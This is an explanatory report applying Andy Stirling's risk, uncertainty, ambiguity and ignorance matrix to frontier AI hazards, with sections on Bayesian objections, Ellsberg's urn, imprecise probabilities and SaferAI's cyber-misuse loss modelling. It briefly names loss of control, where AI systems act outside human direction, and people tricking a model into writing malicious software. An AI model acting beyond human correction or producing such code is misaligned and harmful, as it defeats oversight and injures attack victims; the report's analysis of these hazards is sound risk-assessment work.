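# Placing frontier AI hazards across risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

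## What do risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance mean?

The incertitude matrix is a two-by-two table that sorts incomplete knowledge into risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance, which people tend to conflate in everyday speech. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, presented it in *Keep it complex* (2010), a *Nature* article, with examples from energy, genetically modified (GM) crops and toxic chemicals. The table is useful for artificial intelligence (AI) because anyone making a claim about an AI hazard first needs to ask what kind of knowledge they have about it and what that knowledge justifies claiming.

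A hazard is a possible source of harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its main hazards fall into four groups: deliberate misuse, loss of control (AI systems acting outside human direction in ways people cannot readily correct), social harms whose seriousness is disputed, and unforeseen failures. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI help than without it. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though people define the catastrophe differently.

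Uplift and p(doom) are both expressed as numbers. An experimenter can estimate uplift by giving a model to one group of people, withholding it from a comparable group and counting how many in each complete the task. Nobody can run that experiment for human extinction, and there are no past cases to count. Someone who reads "30%" in both places cannot tell from the figure alone whether it was measured.

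### The two axes

Conventional risk assessment combines two kinds of knowledge. The analyst lists the things that could happen, puts a size on the harm in each case and attaches a probability to each. Multiplying and adding then gives a single figure:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here h is the harm in each outcome, p is its probability and n is the number of outcomes. In a 2007 article for *EMBO Reports*, which a Spanish collection republished as *Ciencia, precaución y evaluación de riesgos* (2009), Stirling asks whether our knowledge of probabilities is sound or problematic, and asks the same about outcomes. The table's rows show knowledge of probabilities and its columns show knowledge of outcomes, which gives four combinations.

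| Condition | Knowledge of probabilities | Knowledge of outcomes | Methods Stirling recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Sound | Sound | Quantitative risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis, statistical modelling |
| Uncertainty | Problematic | Sound | Scenario analysis, sensitivity analysis, decision rules such as minimising regret |
| Ambiguity | Sound | Problematic | Multicriteria mapping, interactive modelling, scenario workshops, Q-method, dissensus methods |
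| Ignorance | Problematic | Problematic | Preference for reversible effects, flexible commitments, adaptable systems and a diversity of approaches |

Under risk, every probability and harm in the sum of probability times harm across outcomes has a defensible value. Under uncertainty, the list of outcomes and their harms are still defensible, but there is no sound basis for the probabilities. Under ambiguity, the probabilities may be beyond dispute, but people disagree about the harms or about which outcomes to include. Under ignorance, nobody knows how many outcomes there are, and the sum omits those that nobody has identified.

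The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes wrote about unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921, and Knight reserved the word "risk" for the measurable kind. Their distinction concerns only probabilities, while Stirling's table also covers doubt about the outcomes.

### An example of each condition

Stirling's standard examples of risk are road and airline safety statistics, familiar diseases, and consumer products in normal use. In each case, the events are numerous, people agree on what counts as one, and next year will probably resemble last year. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on frontier AI, gives the example of a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how it harms the patient, so trials can measure how often the drug causes it at a given dose. But medicine needed more than a century to develop the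 standard vocabularies, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make drug injuries countable. A hazard can therefore move into the risk condition when people define and record it. Stirling cautions that even in familiar fields, an unforeseen possibility or too much averaging can undermine a probabilistic assessment.

Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* uses nuclear reactors as its example of uncertainty. Everyone agrees on what a meltdown with a large release of radioactivity is. For many years, regulators relied on models that put the average chance of one at less than once in a million years per reactor. After Chernobyl in 1986 and three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, Stirling puts the observed rate at worse than once in 4,000 reactor-years, at least 250 times higher. With roughly 400 reactors in the world, that means a major release somewhere about once a decade.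 The observed rate is fragile, since one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, and counting them as a single accident halves it. Stirling accepts that an expert can still offer a personal probability, but he argues that several different numbers would be equally reasonable, so reporting only one overstates what anyone knows.

Ambiguity can persist after an event has happened. *Risky Advice* (Stirling and Alister Scott, Truthout, 2011) gives nuclear power, GM food and the Iraq War as examples. All three had already happened, so their probability was not in question, but people disagreed about whether they had left the world better or worse, in what respects, and compared with which alternatives. In the dispute over GM crops, some people worried about wild plants and insects, others about food safety, and others about farm incomes or social effects. More field trials would have helped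 with parts of this dispute, but they could not have settled how much an injury to a farm worker today should count against damage to a later generation, or whether regulators should ask "is this safe?" or "is this the best option?".

Stirling's main examples of ignorance are the hole in the ozone layer and "mad cow" disease. Chemists thought halogenated hydrocarbons, which include the refrigerant CFCs, were inert and harmless. Early assessments did not consider ozone loss at all, rather than giving it the wrong probability. Similarly, officials were slow to accept that the cattle disease could spread by new routes through animal feed and the human food chain. In the *EMBO Reports* article, Stirling distinguishes ignorance from uncertainty and ambiguity by whether people know and agree on the parameters, meaning what they are trying to measure. Under uncertainty they do, as with flood damage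 or how strongly a substance causes cancer. Under ambiguity they disagree about the parameters, and under ignorance at least some of the parameters have not occurred to them.

Stirling also describes these cases as "early warnings" raised by dissenting voices, so somebody had suspected the harm before the authorities took it seriously. The ignorance was in the official assessment rather than universal. His blog post likewise counts as ignorance both what nobody has thought of and what he calls "wilful blinkers". An agency can remove the blinkers by listening to its critics, but this will not reveal a harm that nobody has thought of.

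### Definitive advice and plural, conditional advice

Stirling drew up the table because he was unhappy with how experts advise governments. He argues that policy-makers want a single "definitive" interpretation, and that experts oblige by turning every kind of doubt into a measurable risk. He recommends advice that is plural, setting out several reasonable readings of the evidence, and conditional, stating the assumptions, questions and values on which each reading depends.

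An invented example shows the difference under uncertainty. A town must choose between no flood wall, a low wall and a high wall. The figures give the total cost of construction and damage, in millions.

| Option | No great flood | Great flood |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 100 |
| Low wall | 20 | 60 |
| High wall | 45 | 45 |

If engineers know the probability of a great flood during the life of the wall, they can calculate which option is cheapest on average: no wall if the probability is below one in three, the low wall if it is between one in three and five in eight, and the high wall if it is above that. If they do not know the probability, the choice depends on the decision rule. A council that hopes for the best possible result builds nothing, and one that wants the least bad worst case builds the high wall. A council that wants to minimise regret, meaning the gap between what it pays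 and what it would have paid with foresight, builds the low wall, where the largest possible regret is 20, compared with 45 for the high wall and 55 for no wall. An adviser in the definitive style tells the council to build the low wall, while one in Stirling's style provides the table and the break-points and explains which choice follows from each attitude.

Stirling's argument about ambiguity comes from the theory of rational choice. Suppose three advisers rank three kinds of farming. The first ranks organic first, then conventional, then GM; the second ranks conventional first, then GM, then organic; the third ranks GM first, then organic, then conventional. Two of the three prefer organic to conventional, two prefer conventional to GM, and two prefer GM to organic, so majority voting produces no winner. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining such rankings can avoid every difficulty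 of this kind while meeting a few mild conditions of fairness and consistency. Stirling concludes that when ambiguity rules, a definitive "science-based" decision is a contradiction in terms. This goes further than Arrow's theorem, which shows only that a unique answer is not guaranteed. In many disputes, people with different values still put the same option first, or agree that one option is intolerable. An adviser therefore has to check whether a ranking stays the same under different values before presenting it as what the science requires.

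The best evidence that definitive advice misleads comes from energy policy, one of the most mature fields of quantitative comparison. Stirling presents 63 peer-reviewed studies, from literature surveyed by Sundqvist and colleagues, of the health and environmental costs of generating electricity by different means. Many of the studies report a very narrow range around their result, or none at all. Yet their results differ by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlap so much that a minister could find support for almost any ranking of the technologies.

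Some of this spread reflects real differences between plants. A coal plant beside a city does more harm than the same plant in a desert, and an old plant does more than a new one, so studies of different plants ought to disagree. The spread therefore exaggerates how much experts would differ about any one power station. Stirling himself attributes the spread to framing, by which he means choices about where to draw the boundaries of the analysis, how to handle time, which methods to use and what to count as proof. Analysts may differ over whether to include the mine as well as the power station, or whether to discount harms that fall a century from now, without anyone making an arithmetic mistake. The narrow ranges are misleading because each covers only the error that remains after the analyst has made those choices, not the effect of choosing differently. A narrow range around one estimate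 is thus poor evidence that a hazard belongs under risk. A better test is whether independent teams, starting from different reasonable assumptions, reach roughly the same result.

An obvious objection is that governments have to decide, and a set of conditional opinions does not help them. Stirling encountered this objection over a 1999 study, funded by Unilever, in which he and colleagues used multicriteria mapping to examine how leading British science advisers saw GM crops. The method records how each person scores the options and weights each criterion, then shows how the overall ranking differs between people. The advisers differed strikingly, although the committees on which such people sit usually issue a single recommendation. Civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", but Mo Mowlam, the minister responsible, welcomed them. Stirling also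 points to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons and still sets one interest rate.

The Bank is the stronger of these examples because it routinely combines open disagreement with a firm decision. The GM story rests on one minister's reaction, as told by the person who designed the method. Stirling took part in another trial of the approach, the British government's 2003 science review of GM crops. The review set out gaps in knowledge and divergent views, and gave the technology "neither a red nor a green light". He says it helped supporters and critics work together, but it was unpopular in some quarters, and by 2010 nobody had repeated it.

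### Separate boxes or aspects of one problem?

In Stirling's scheme, a problem can fall in more than one square of the two-by-two table, although the layout encourages people to pick just one. In the *EMBO Reports* article, he describes the four conditions as neither discrete nor mutually exclusive, and says that in the real world they usually appear together, in varying degrees. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, repeats that they "typically occur together" and calls the scheme "not a taxonomy, but a heuristic distinction".

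His own examples support this. He treats nuclear power as a case of uncertainty when the question is how often reactors melt down, and as a case of ambiguity when the question is whether nuclear power leaves the world better off. It also comes up in comparisons of energy costs, where analysts act as though they were dealing with risk. The placement depends on the question being asked, and a topic as broad as nuclear power raises many questions.

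There is also a logical reason not to treat the four conditions as boxes. Suppose nobody can predict a pesticide's effect on bees, and farmers and beekeepers judge its benefits differently. Knowledge of both the probabilities and the outcomes is problematic, so the table, read literally, puts the case under ignorance, even though everyone involved can name the outcomes. This happens because the horizontal axis covers both disagreement about possibilities and failure to think of them, and the table has no separate square for disagreement combined with unknown probabilities. Treating the conditions as aspects of a case solves the problem. The pesticide case then involves uncertainty about how many bees will die and ambiguity about how much their deaths matter, and "ignorance" is reserved for possibilities nobody has thought of.

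This reading weakens one of Stirling's stronger statements. He writes in the *EMBO Reports* article that the techniques of risk assessment are simply not applicable outside the strict condition of risk. If most real problems mix the conditions, this can rule out the techniques only for the parts of a problem that lack sound probabilities or agreed outcomes. In 2016 Stirling allows for this, saying that the other methods can supplement risk assessment and need not replace it. For AI, it follows that "misuse" and "loss of control" are too broad to place under a single condition and have to be divided into narrower questions first.

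A hazard's placement also needs a date, because it can change as people learn more. Stirling insists that uncertainty is a state of knowledge and not a feature of the world, and the same holds for the other three conditions. Ozone depletion, for example, was once a case of ignorance, but scientists now measure it.

### Other meanings of "ambiguity"

Stirling regards the labels as secondary and admits that other writers use them quite differently. Here, the four words have the meanings given in the table. Stirling suggests "incertitude" for all kinds of incomplete knowledge, because "uncertainty" is so often a euphemism for risk.

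"Ambiguity" causes the most confusion. Decision theorists, following Daniel Ellsberg's work of the early 1960s, use it for situations with unknown probabilities, which Stirling calls uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a similar usage in medicine, where Han's scheme for clinical decisions separates the probability of an outcome from ambiguity about that probability. For climate policy, Smith and Stern (2011) list ambiguity as one variety of uncertainty, alongside imprecision, intractability and indeterminism. Anyone applying a finding about "ambiguity" from one of these fields to another should therefore first check how the source uses the word.

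By "deep ambiguity" in frontier AI, Carpenter and colleagues mean something close to Stirling's ignorance. They argue that analysts have neither observed nor anticipated many of the possible harms. They distinguish this from Knight's uncertainty, in which people can list the events but don't know their probabilities. A probability distribution requires a complete list of distinct events, and the list of AI catastrophes is incomplete. Disagreement about values, which defines ambiguity for Stirling, plays little part in their argument. They go further than he does in one respect, by formally modelling how people might come to attach estimates to imagined events.

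"Deep" has a broader sense in food safety. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, assessors may leave a doubt out of their figures either because they cannot define the question well enough or because they can define it but cannot judge the size of the doubt. Some writers call both kinds of doubt "deep". The two reasons correspond roughly to the two axes of Stirling's table, so a doubt called "deep" could belong under any of the three conditions other than risk.

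Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, uses "ambiguity" in yet another way. In announcing a revision of its safety policy, it describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the danger is low, but the results don't strongly support the claim that the danger is high either. The evidence doesn't show how much the models would help with a biological attack, though nobody disputes that such an attack would be a harm, and the kind of misuse is clear enough. In Stirling's vocabulary, this is mainly uncertainty, and more research is the natural response. Anthropic has supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were inconclusive, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

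## Is uncertainty different from risk if any belief can be given a number?

Someone who does not know how much a model would help a biological attacker can still put a number on their belief about it. One influential school of thought holds that a rational person always can. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage treated probability as a measure of a person's confidence rather than a fact about the world. On this subjective view, anyone whose beliefs are consistent has a probability for everything, including events that have never happened. If no probability is ever missing, risk and uncertainty are the same, and Stirling's four conditions reduce to two.

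The objection is serious because economists still treat this theory as the standard account of rational choice. The theory's supporters usually call themselves Bayesians, after Thomas Bayes, whose theorem is the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

### The betting argument

Ramsey's *Truth and probability* (1931) measures a belief by the odds at which a person would bet on it. The argument that developed from this idea has four steps.

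1. Take any claim, and imagine a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Ask a person for the price at which she would be equally willing to buy the ticket or sell it. If she says $0.30, her degree of belief in the claim is 0.3.
2. Ask for her prices on related claims, and check them against the rules of probability. One rule is that the figures for a claim and its denial must add up to 1.
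3. If her prices break the rules, a bookmaker can pick a set of bets, each at a price she has called fair, on which she loses money whatever happens.
4. A person whose own prices commit her to a certain loss has inconsistent beliefs. Rational degrees of belief must therefore obey the rules of probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who has a degree of belief of 0.51 in both a claim and its denial. She pays $1.02 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if the claim is true and one that pays $1 if it is false, so she is certain to lose two cents. If both figures had been 0.40, the bookmaker would have bought the two tickets from her for $0.80 and collected $1.

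Critics point out that no such bookmaker exists and that some bets could never pay out, such as a bet on human extinction, which nobody would be left to collect. Bayesians can reply that the bookmaker only serves to expose an inconsistency that is there anyway. The argument is more vulnerable in step 1, which assumes that a person has a single price for both buying and selling. A cautious person might buy the ticket for up to $0.20, sell it for no less than $0.60 and decline to trade in between. People can hold ranges like this without guaranteeing themselves a loss. The argument therefore shows that anyone with exact prices should make them consistent, but not that everyone should have an exact price for everything.

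Savage started from preferences between actions instead of prices. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven postulates behaves as though she assigned one probability to each event and chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. But his postulates require her to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out the objection that being undecided is different from being indifferent. A slightly higher salary for one of two jobs settles the choice for someone who is indifferent between them, but it may not for someone who is undecided.

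Even if Savage was right, consistency is a weak requirement. An analyst who gives catastrophe a probability of 1% and no catastrophe 99% is consistent, and so is one who says 90% and 10%. On the subjective view each of them has a number, but that number may not have a sound basis, and the matrix is about whether it does. Stirling already accepts that an expert can offer a personal probability, so the objection doesn't refute his main point.

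Bayesians can also distinguish well-grounded probabilities from poorly grounded ones. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and another has never been tossed and might be biased to any degree. A person who starts by treating every degree of bias as equally likely puts the probability of heads at 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads once, her probability rises to about 50.5% for the tested coin and 67% for the untested one. A Bayesian can therefore reject the word "uncertainty" and still keep a distinction close to Stirling's, between probabilities that new evidence will barely change and those it may change a lot.

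### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg devised the best-known challenge to Savage. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person draws one ball and can win $100 with any of four bets.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
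| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In both cases they chose the bet with a known chance of winning. Each choice looks sensible, but no single set of probabilities can explain both. Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow. Preferring "red" to "black" implies that

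r > b

and preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that

b + y > r + y

Subtracting y from both sides of the second line leaves b > r, which contradicts the first. The choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle, that a preference between two bets should not depend on an outcome where both pay the same. A yellow ball pays nothing on "red" or "black" and $100 on either of the other two bets, so it should not affect either choice.

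Bayesians reply that the common choices are mistakes, which people would correct on reflection. Ellsberg tested this by putting his bets to leading decision theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu chose consistently. Howard Raiffa tended not to, but felt guilty and went back to analyse the problem. Others, including Savage himself, broke the rules and stood by their choices. The exercise was informal and involved only a few colleagues, but it shows that the pattern is not just a mistake by people who misunderstand the theory. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that the behaviour was deliberate and orderly, and that no meaningful probabilities could explain it.

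Raiffa's counter-argument is stronger than the charge of carelessness. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet a person gets. Under plan A, heads gives her "red" and tails gives her "black or yellow". Under plan B, heads gives her "black" and tails gives her "red or yellow". Someone with the common preferences prefers plan A's bet whichever way the coin lands, so she ought to prefer plan A. Yet whatever colour the ball is, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer an even chance of $100 and she has no reason to prefer either. Ellsberg answered that adding the coin changes the problem. This is a reasonable reply, because the coin cancels out the unknown mix of black and yellow, and a person who faces just one of the original bets has no such protection.

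Other explanations are consistent with Savage's theory. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, suggest that people bring habits from ordinary life, where anyone who offers a bet may have rigged it. Someone who suspects that the organiser will remove the black balls if she bets on black has a good Bayesian reason to avoid that bet. Researchers also disagree about how common the pattern is. Many experiments have reproduced it, but some later ones suggest that it is rarer than previously thought.

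Both sides can agree about the evidence in the urn example, even though it does not settle which choices are rational. The probability of one third for red comes from a count, while a Bayesian who also assigns one third to black is relying on the symmetry between black and yellow. Looking inside the urn could change her probability for black but not for red, so she has a reason to pay to look. If she considers every number of black balls from 0 to 60 equally likely, looking before she chooses between "red" and "black" raises her average winnings from $33 to about $42. So even someone who rejects Stirling's vocabulary needs to know which of her probabilities rest on a count in order to judge where research would be worth the cost.

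### Using a range of probabilities

Some theorists don't require every belief to have a single numerical probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts that Keynes denied in 1921 that practical judgement could put a number on every probability. An imprecise probability is a set of probabilities, often summarised as a range. For the urn, the set includes every distribution that gives red one third and divides the other two thirds between black and yellow. The probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but the probability of "black or yellow" is always exactly 2/3. The set is like a committee whose members each hold a different exact opinion that fits the evidence.

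A person who judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning will make both of the common choices. The range alone does not produce this result. Steele (2007), in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, argues that sets of probabilities can make Ellsberg's choices permissible, but that something more has to explain why a person firmly prefers one bet to another. Ellsberg supplied a rule that mixes a best estimate with the worst case:

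value of a bet = ρ × (expected payoff on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff)

Here ρ is the person's confidence in her best estimate, from 0 to 1. If her best estimate is one third for each colour, "red" is worth $33 and "black" is worth $33 multiplied by ρ. "Black or yellow" is worth $67, and "red or yellow" is worth $33 plus $33 multiplied by ρ. Both common choices follow whenever ρ is below 1. At full confidence, when ρ equals 1, the rule is the same as Savage's.

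Ranges are also useful in more practical cases. Suppose an AI developer has a monitoring system and a shutdown procedure, each of which fails in 10% of emergencies, and nobody knows whether they tend to fail together. The probability that both fail could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Getting 1% requires assuming that the failures are independent, and getting any other single figure also requires an assumption about how they are connected.

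A range can also preserve a disagreement that an average hides. Suppose two experts agree that these two safeguards fail independently, but one puts the probability of each failure at 1/3 and the other at 2/3. Their probabilities for a double failure are then 1/9 and 4/9. Averaging their opinions gives 1/2 for each failure and 5/18 for a double failure, which is higher than the 1/4 expected if the failures were independent. The averaged probabilities therefore imply that the failures are correlated, which both experts reject.

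Ranges of probabilities make some decisions harder. In Adam Elga's example, a person is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, while the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If her probability of heads runs from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet runs from −$10 to $15, so she may refuse either. But if she refuses both, she passes up the $5 profit that taking both would guarantee. Elga concluded that rational people need exact probabilities. Critics found decision rules for ranges that forbid refusing both bets, which he acknowledged in a correction. However, those rules give odd results in other problems, and theorists still have no generally accepted rule for acting on a range.

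Learning from evidence can also be a problem. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Someone who begins with a range of 1% to 99% ends up with a range of roughly 9% to 99.9%. Someone who begins with 0 to 100% stays there, however much evidence of this kind arrives. To learn anything, she has to rule out the extremes at the start, which she may struggle to justify.

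The width of a range doesn't reliably show how much evidence lies behind it, either. Two equally trustworthy witnesses who contradict each other may leave a person with a wide range even though she has plenty of evidence. Imprecise probability is a good way to report uncertainty, but analysts still have to explain where the ends of the range come from.

### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

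Ellsberg's urn is an easy case in one respect, because everyone knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow. Both single probabilities and ranges require a list of possible outcomes like this one. Ignorance is a separate problem because the list is incomplete, and replacing a number with a range does not add the missing outcomes.

Another of Elga's examples is closer to ignorance. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Giving every possibility the same probability doesn't work, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. It is one half if they are "toothpaste" and "not toothpaste", and one third if they are "toothpaste", "sea creature" and "anything else".

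Carpenter and colleagues divide possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future dangers only from past experience. Writing scenarios can move a catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

The usual way to fix an incomplete list of outcomes is to add a catch-all, "something else", which makes the list complete by definition. For example, an analyst who has identified three ways an AI system could fail would add "something else" as a fourth.

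| Outcome | Probability | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Failure B | 5% | 40 | 2 |
| Failure C | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| Something else | 3% | ? | ? |
| No failure | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities now add up to 100%, and the analyst has admitted that the list may be missing something. But she cannot fill in the harm for "something else". A harm of 10 would add 0.3 to the expected total of 5, while a harm of 10,000 would add 300. Insurers face the same difficulty. Carpenter and colleagues borrow a simple model of catastrophic losses from insurance, in which the total loss is the sum of the losses from each event. Estimating that total requires some idea of how large each loss might be, as well as how often events occur.

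The catch-all also gives her no way to learn from odd observations. Suppose the system produces a strange error message that has a 1% chance of appearing if one of the listed outcomes is correct. To apply Bayes's theorem, the analyst has to say how likely the message would be under "something else". An answer of 50% raises the probability of "something else" from 3% to about 61%, while an answer of 0.1% lowers it to about 0.3%. She has no grounds for choosing between these answers, because "something else" describes no mechanism that would produce an error message. For the same reason, an engineer can't use it to decide what to test or which safeguard to build.

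A Bayesian can avoid the catch-all by listing only two outcomes, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", which together cover every possibility. Forecasts of human extinction rely on a division like this. The probabilities are then coherent, but "catastrophe" still includes the unlisted routes to it. Anyone who estimates its probability must allow for those routes, and studying the known ones can't show how much to allow.

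### Five tests for placing a hazard

Bayesians, supporters of ranges and followers of Stirling can all use the following tests, because each group needs to know how well the evidence supports a number. A Bayesian can use the answers to judge how easily her probability might change, and a supporter of ranges can use them to decide how wide a range to report. In this report, the answers help show which of Stirling's conditions are present in a hazard, though there is no formula for combining them.

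1. Is there an agreed list of outcomes? If people disagree about what belongs on the list or what counts as harm, the hazard involves ambiguity. If informed people keep discovering outcomes that had not occurred to anyone, it involves ignorance. The outcomes must be specific enough for observers to tell whether each has happened and how bad it was, since almost everyone can agree that "something might go wrong".

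2. Are there relevant frequencies or a validated model? Frequencies are relevant when the cases behind them resemble the one in question, and a model is validated when its predictions have matched events that its builders did not use to construct it. If the outcomes are agreed and either kind of evidence exists, the hazard is a candidate for risk. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in a chapter of Steffen's *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (2025), note that people could easily foresee someone tricking a general-purpose model into writing malicious software, but that it was unclear how to attach a probability to this before large-scale release. Wide use can supply some of the missing data, provided somebody counts the incidents and the next model is not too different. The count must also be of the right thing. How often a model produces malicious code is not how often the code does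 damage, which also depends on how many people are exposed and how well they can protect themselves.

3. Do independent estimates converge? Agreement between teams that use different reasonable assumptions is evidence for risk, and a wide spread points to uncertainty, provided the teams are estimating the same thing. Agreement between teams that share data and methods counts for much less. Nor does it help to bring experts together until their numbers match. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, argues that an imprecise probability may remain imprecise despite reflection if no new information arrives. Convergence can't rule out ignorance either, since chemists once agreed that CFCs were harmless.

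4. Does disagreement survive shared evidence? Suppose one person gives a claim a probability of 1% and another gives it 50%. If they then see three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the claim is true, they should move to about 91% and 99.9%. A dispute about facts tends to shrink like this when the evidence is plentiful and people agree on how to read it. If the dispute persists, ask both sides to accept the same probability for the sake of argument. If they still disagree about how much the outcome matters, the hazard involves ambiguity. If the disagreement vanishes, it was about the probability, and the hazard involves uncertainty.

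5. How often have recent events been of an unlisted kind? To find out, somebody has to write down the expected kinds of failure, date the list and compare it with what happens next. If 15 of the next 40 incidents fit nothing on the list, ignorance is a large part of the problem, and if only one does, the list is doing well. The categories must be narrow, because a heading such as "misuse" would cover almost any surprise. The result also depends on which incidents people notice and report. Even a good score among small failures says little about rare catastrophes, which may come about in ways that small failures never reveal.

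## How far can the misuse of AI be measured as a risk?

Misuse is more likely than the other main hazards to pass the tests for risk. Criminals already attack computer systems, so investigators can count the attacks and add up the losses. These counts are the main evidence about cyber misuse. Researchers can also run experiments to measure how much AI improves the skills an attacker would need, and these experiments are the main evidence about biological misuse. Neither kind of evidence covers every step from a capable model to an injured victim, so researchers have to fill the gaps with judgement.

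### From test scores to expected losses

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made one of the first systematic attempts to estimate the harm a model might cause from what it can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. AI developers usually test a model's abilities and add safeguards once it scores above a certain level. SaferAI objects that a high score doesn't show how many people would use the model in an attack, how much damage they would do, or how much of that damage a safeguard would prevent.

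Its formula for each type of attack multiplies four factors:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The method has six steps.

1. Choose the scenarios. SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept nine combinations. They range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to the most capable state agencies stealing secrets.
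2. Break each scenario into the four factors. The probability of success is itself a product, because an attacker usually has to complete several steps, such as getting into a network and then taking control of other machines on it.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. SaferAI drew on government agencies, police, security companies and the press, and had a specialist review each set of figures.
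4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to represent AI ability. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to find them.
5. Ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task. This is expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical judgements where data are scarce.
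6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range of possible annual losses.

The expert judgements are the weakest part of the measurement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the cyber report that no objective data connect a benchmark score to any of the four factors. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. All nine worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, in which criminals lock and steal a victim's files and demand payment. The experts estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 questions. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop and then answered again.

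Doing this for every scenario would have taken too much of the experts' time, so SaferAI simulated experts for the other eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, answered as five invented specialists with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

In the final step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and records the result. Repeating this many times produces a spread of results. Drawing all the values in each round from the same expert is sensible because an expert who expects AI to attract many new attackers may well also expect it to raise their success rate.

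### How small differences multiply

To illustrate the formula, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. Suppose also that AI then raises all four factors modestly.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per actor each year | 10 | 12 | × 1.2 |
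| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected annual harm | $10 million | $29.7 million | × 2.97 |

Expected harm has risen by 197%, although no factor has doubled. An evaluator who looked only at the probability of success would see a rise of 50% and miss the additional attackers.

Help with a single step can change an attack's probability of success. If an attack has four steps, and attackers who reach each one complete it 40%, 50%, 50% and 20% of the time, then 2% of attempts succeed. If a model raises the last figure alone from 20% to 30%, 3% of attempts succeed.

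Disagreements between experts multiply in the same way. If a second expert doubles every factor in the "with AI" column, her total is about $475 million, 16 times the first expert's $29.7 million, even though they differ by only a factor of two on each question.

If two experts disagree twofold on each of four factors, their overall estimates can differ by at most sixteenfold. If a coin toss decided which expert gave the higher figure for each factor, many of the differences would cancel out. The estimates would be the same three times in eight, fourfold apart half the time, and sixteenfold apart one time in eight. But real disagreements are unlikely to be this random, because an expert who thinks AI models are very useful to criminals has a reason to give higher figures for all four factors.

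### What SaferAI found

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated annual losses were higher when attackers had the best AI systems of October 2025 than when they had no useful AI. SaferAI calls this increase "uplift" too, although it covers all of the expected harm, not only a person's success at a task. The largest increase was in email fraud by amateurs. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write convincing personal messages and gather information about their recipients. Estimated losses rose significantly again when Murray and colleagues assumed a future model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

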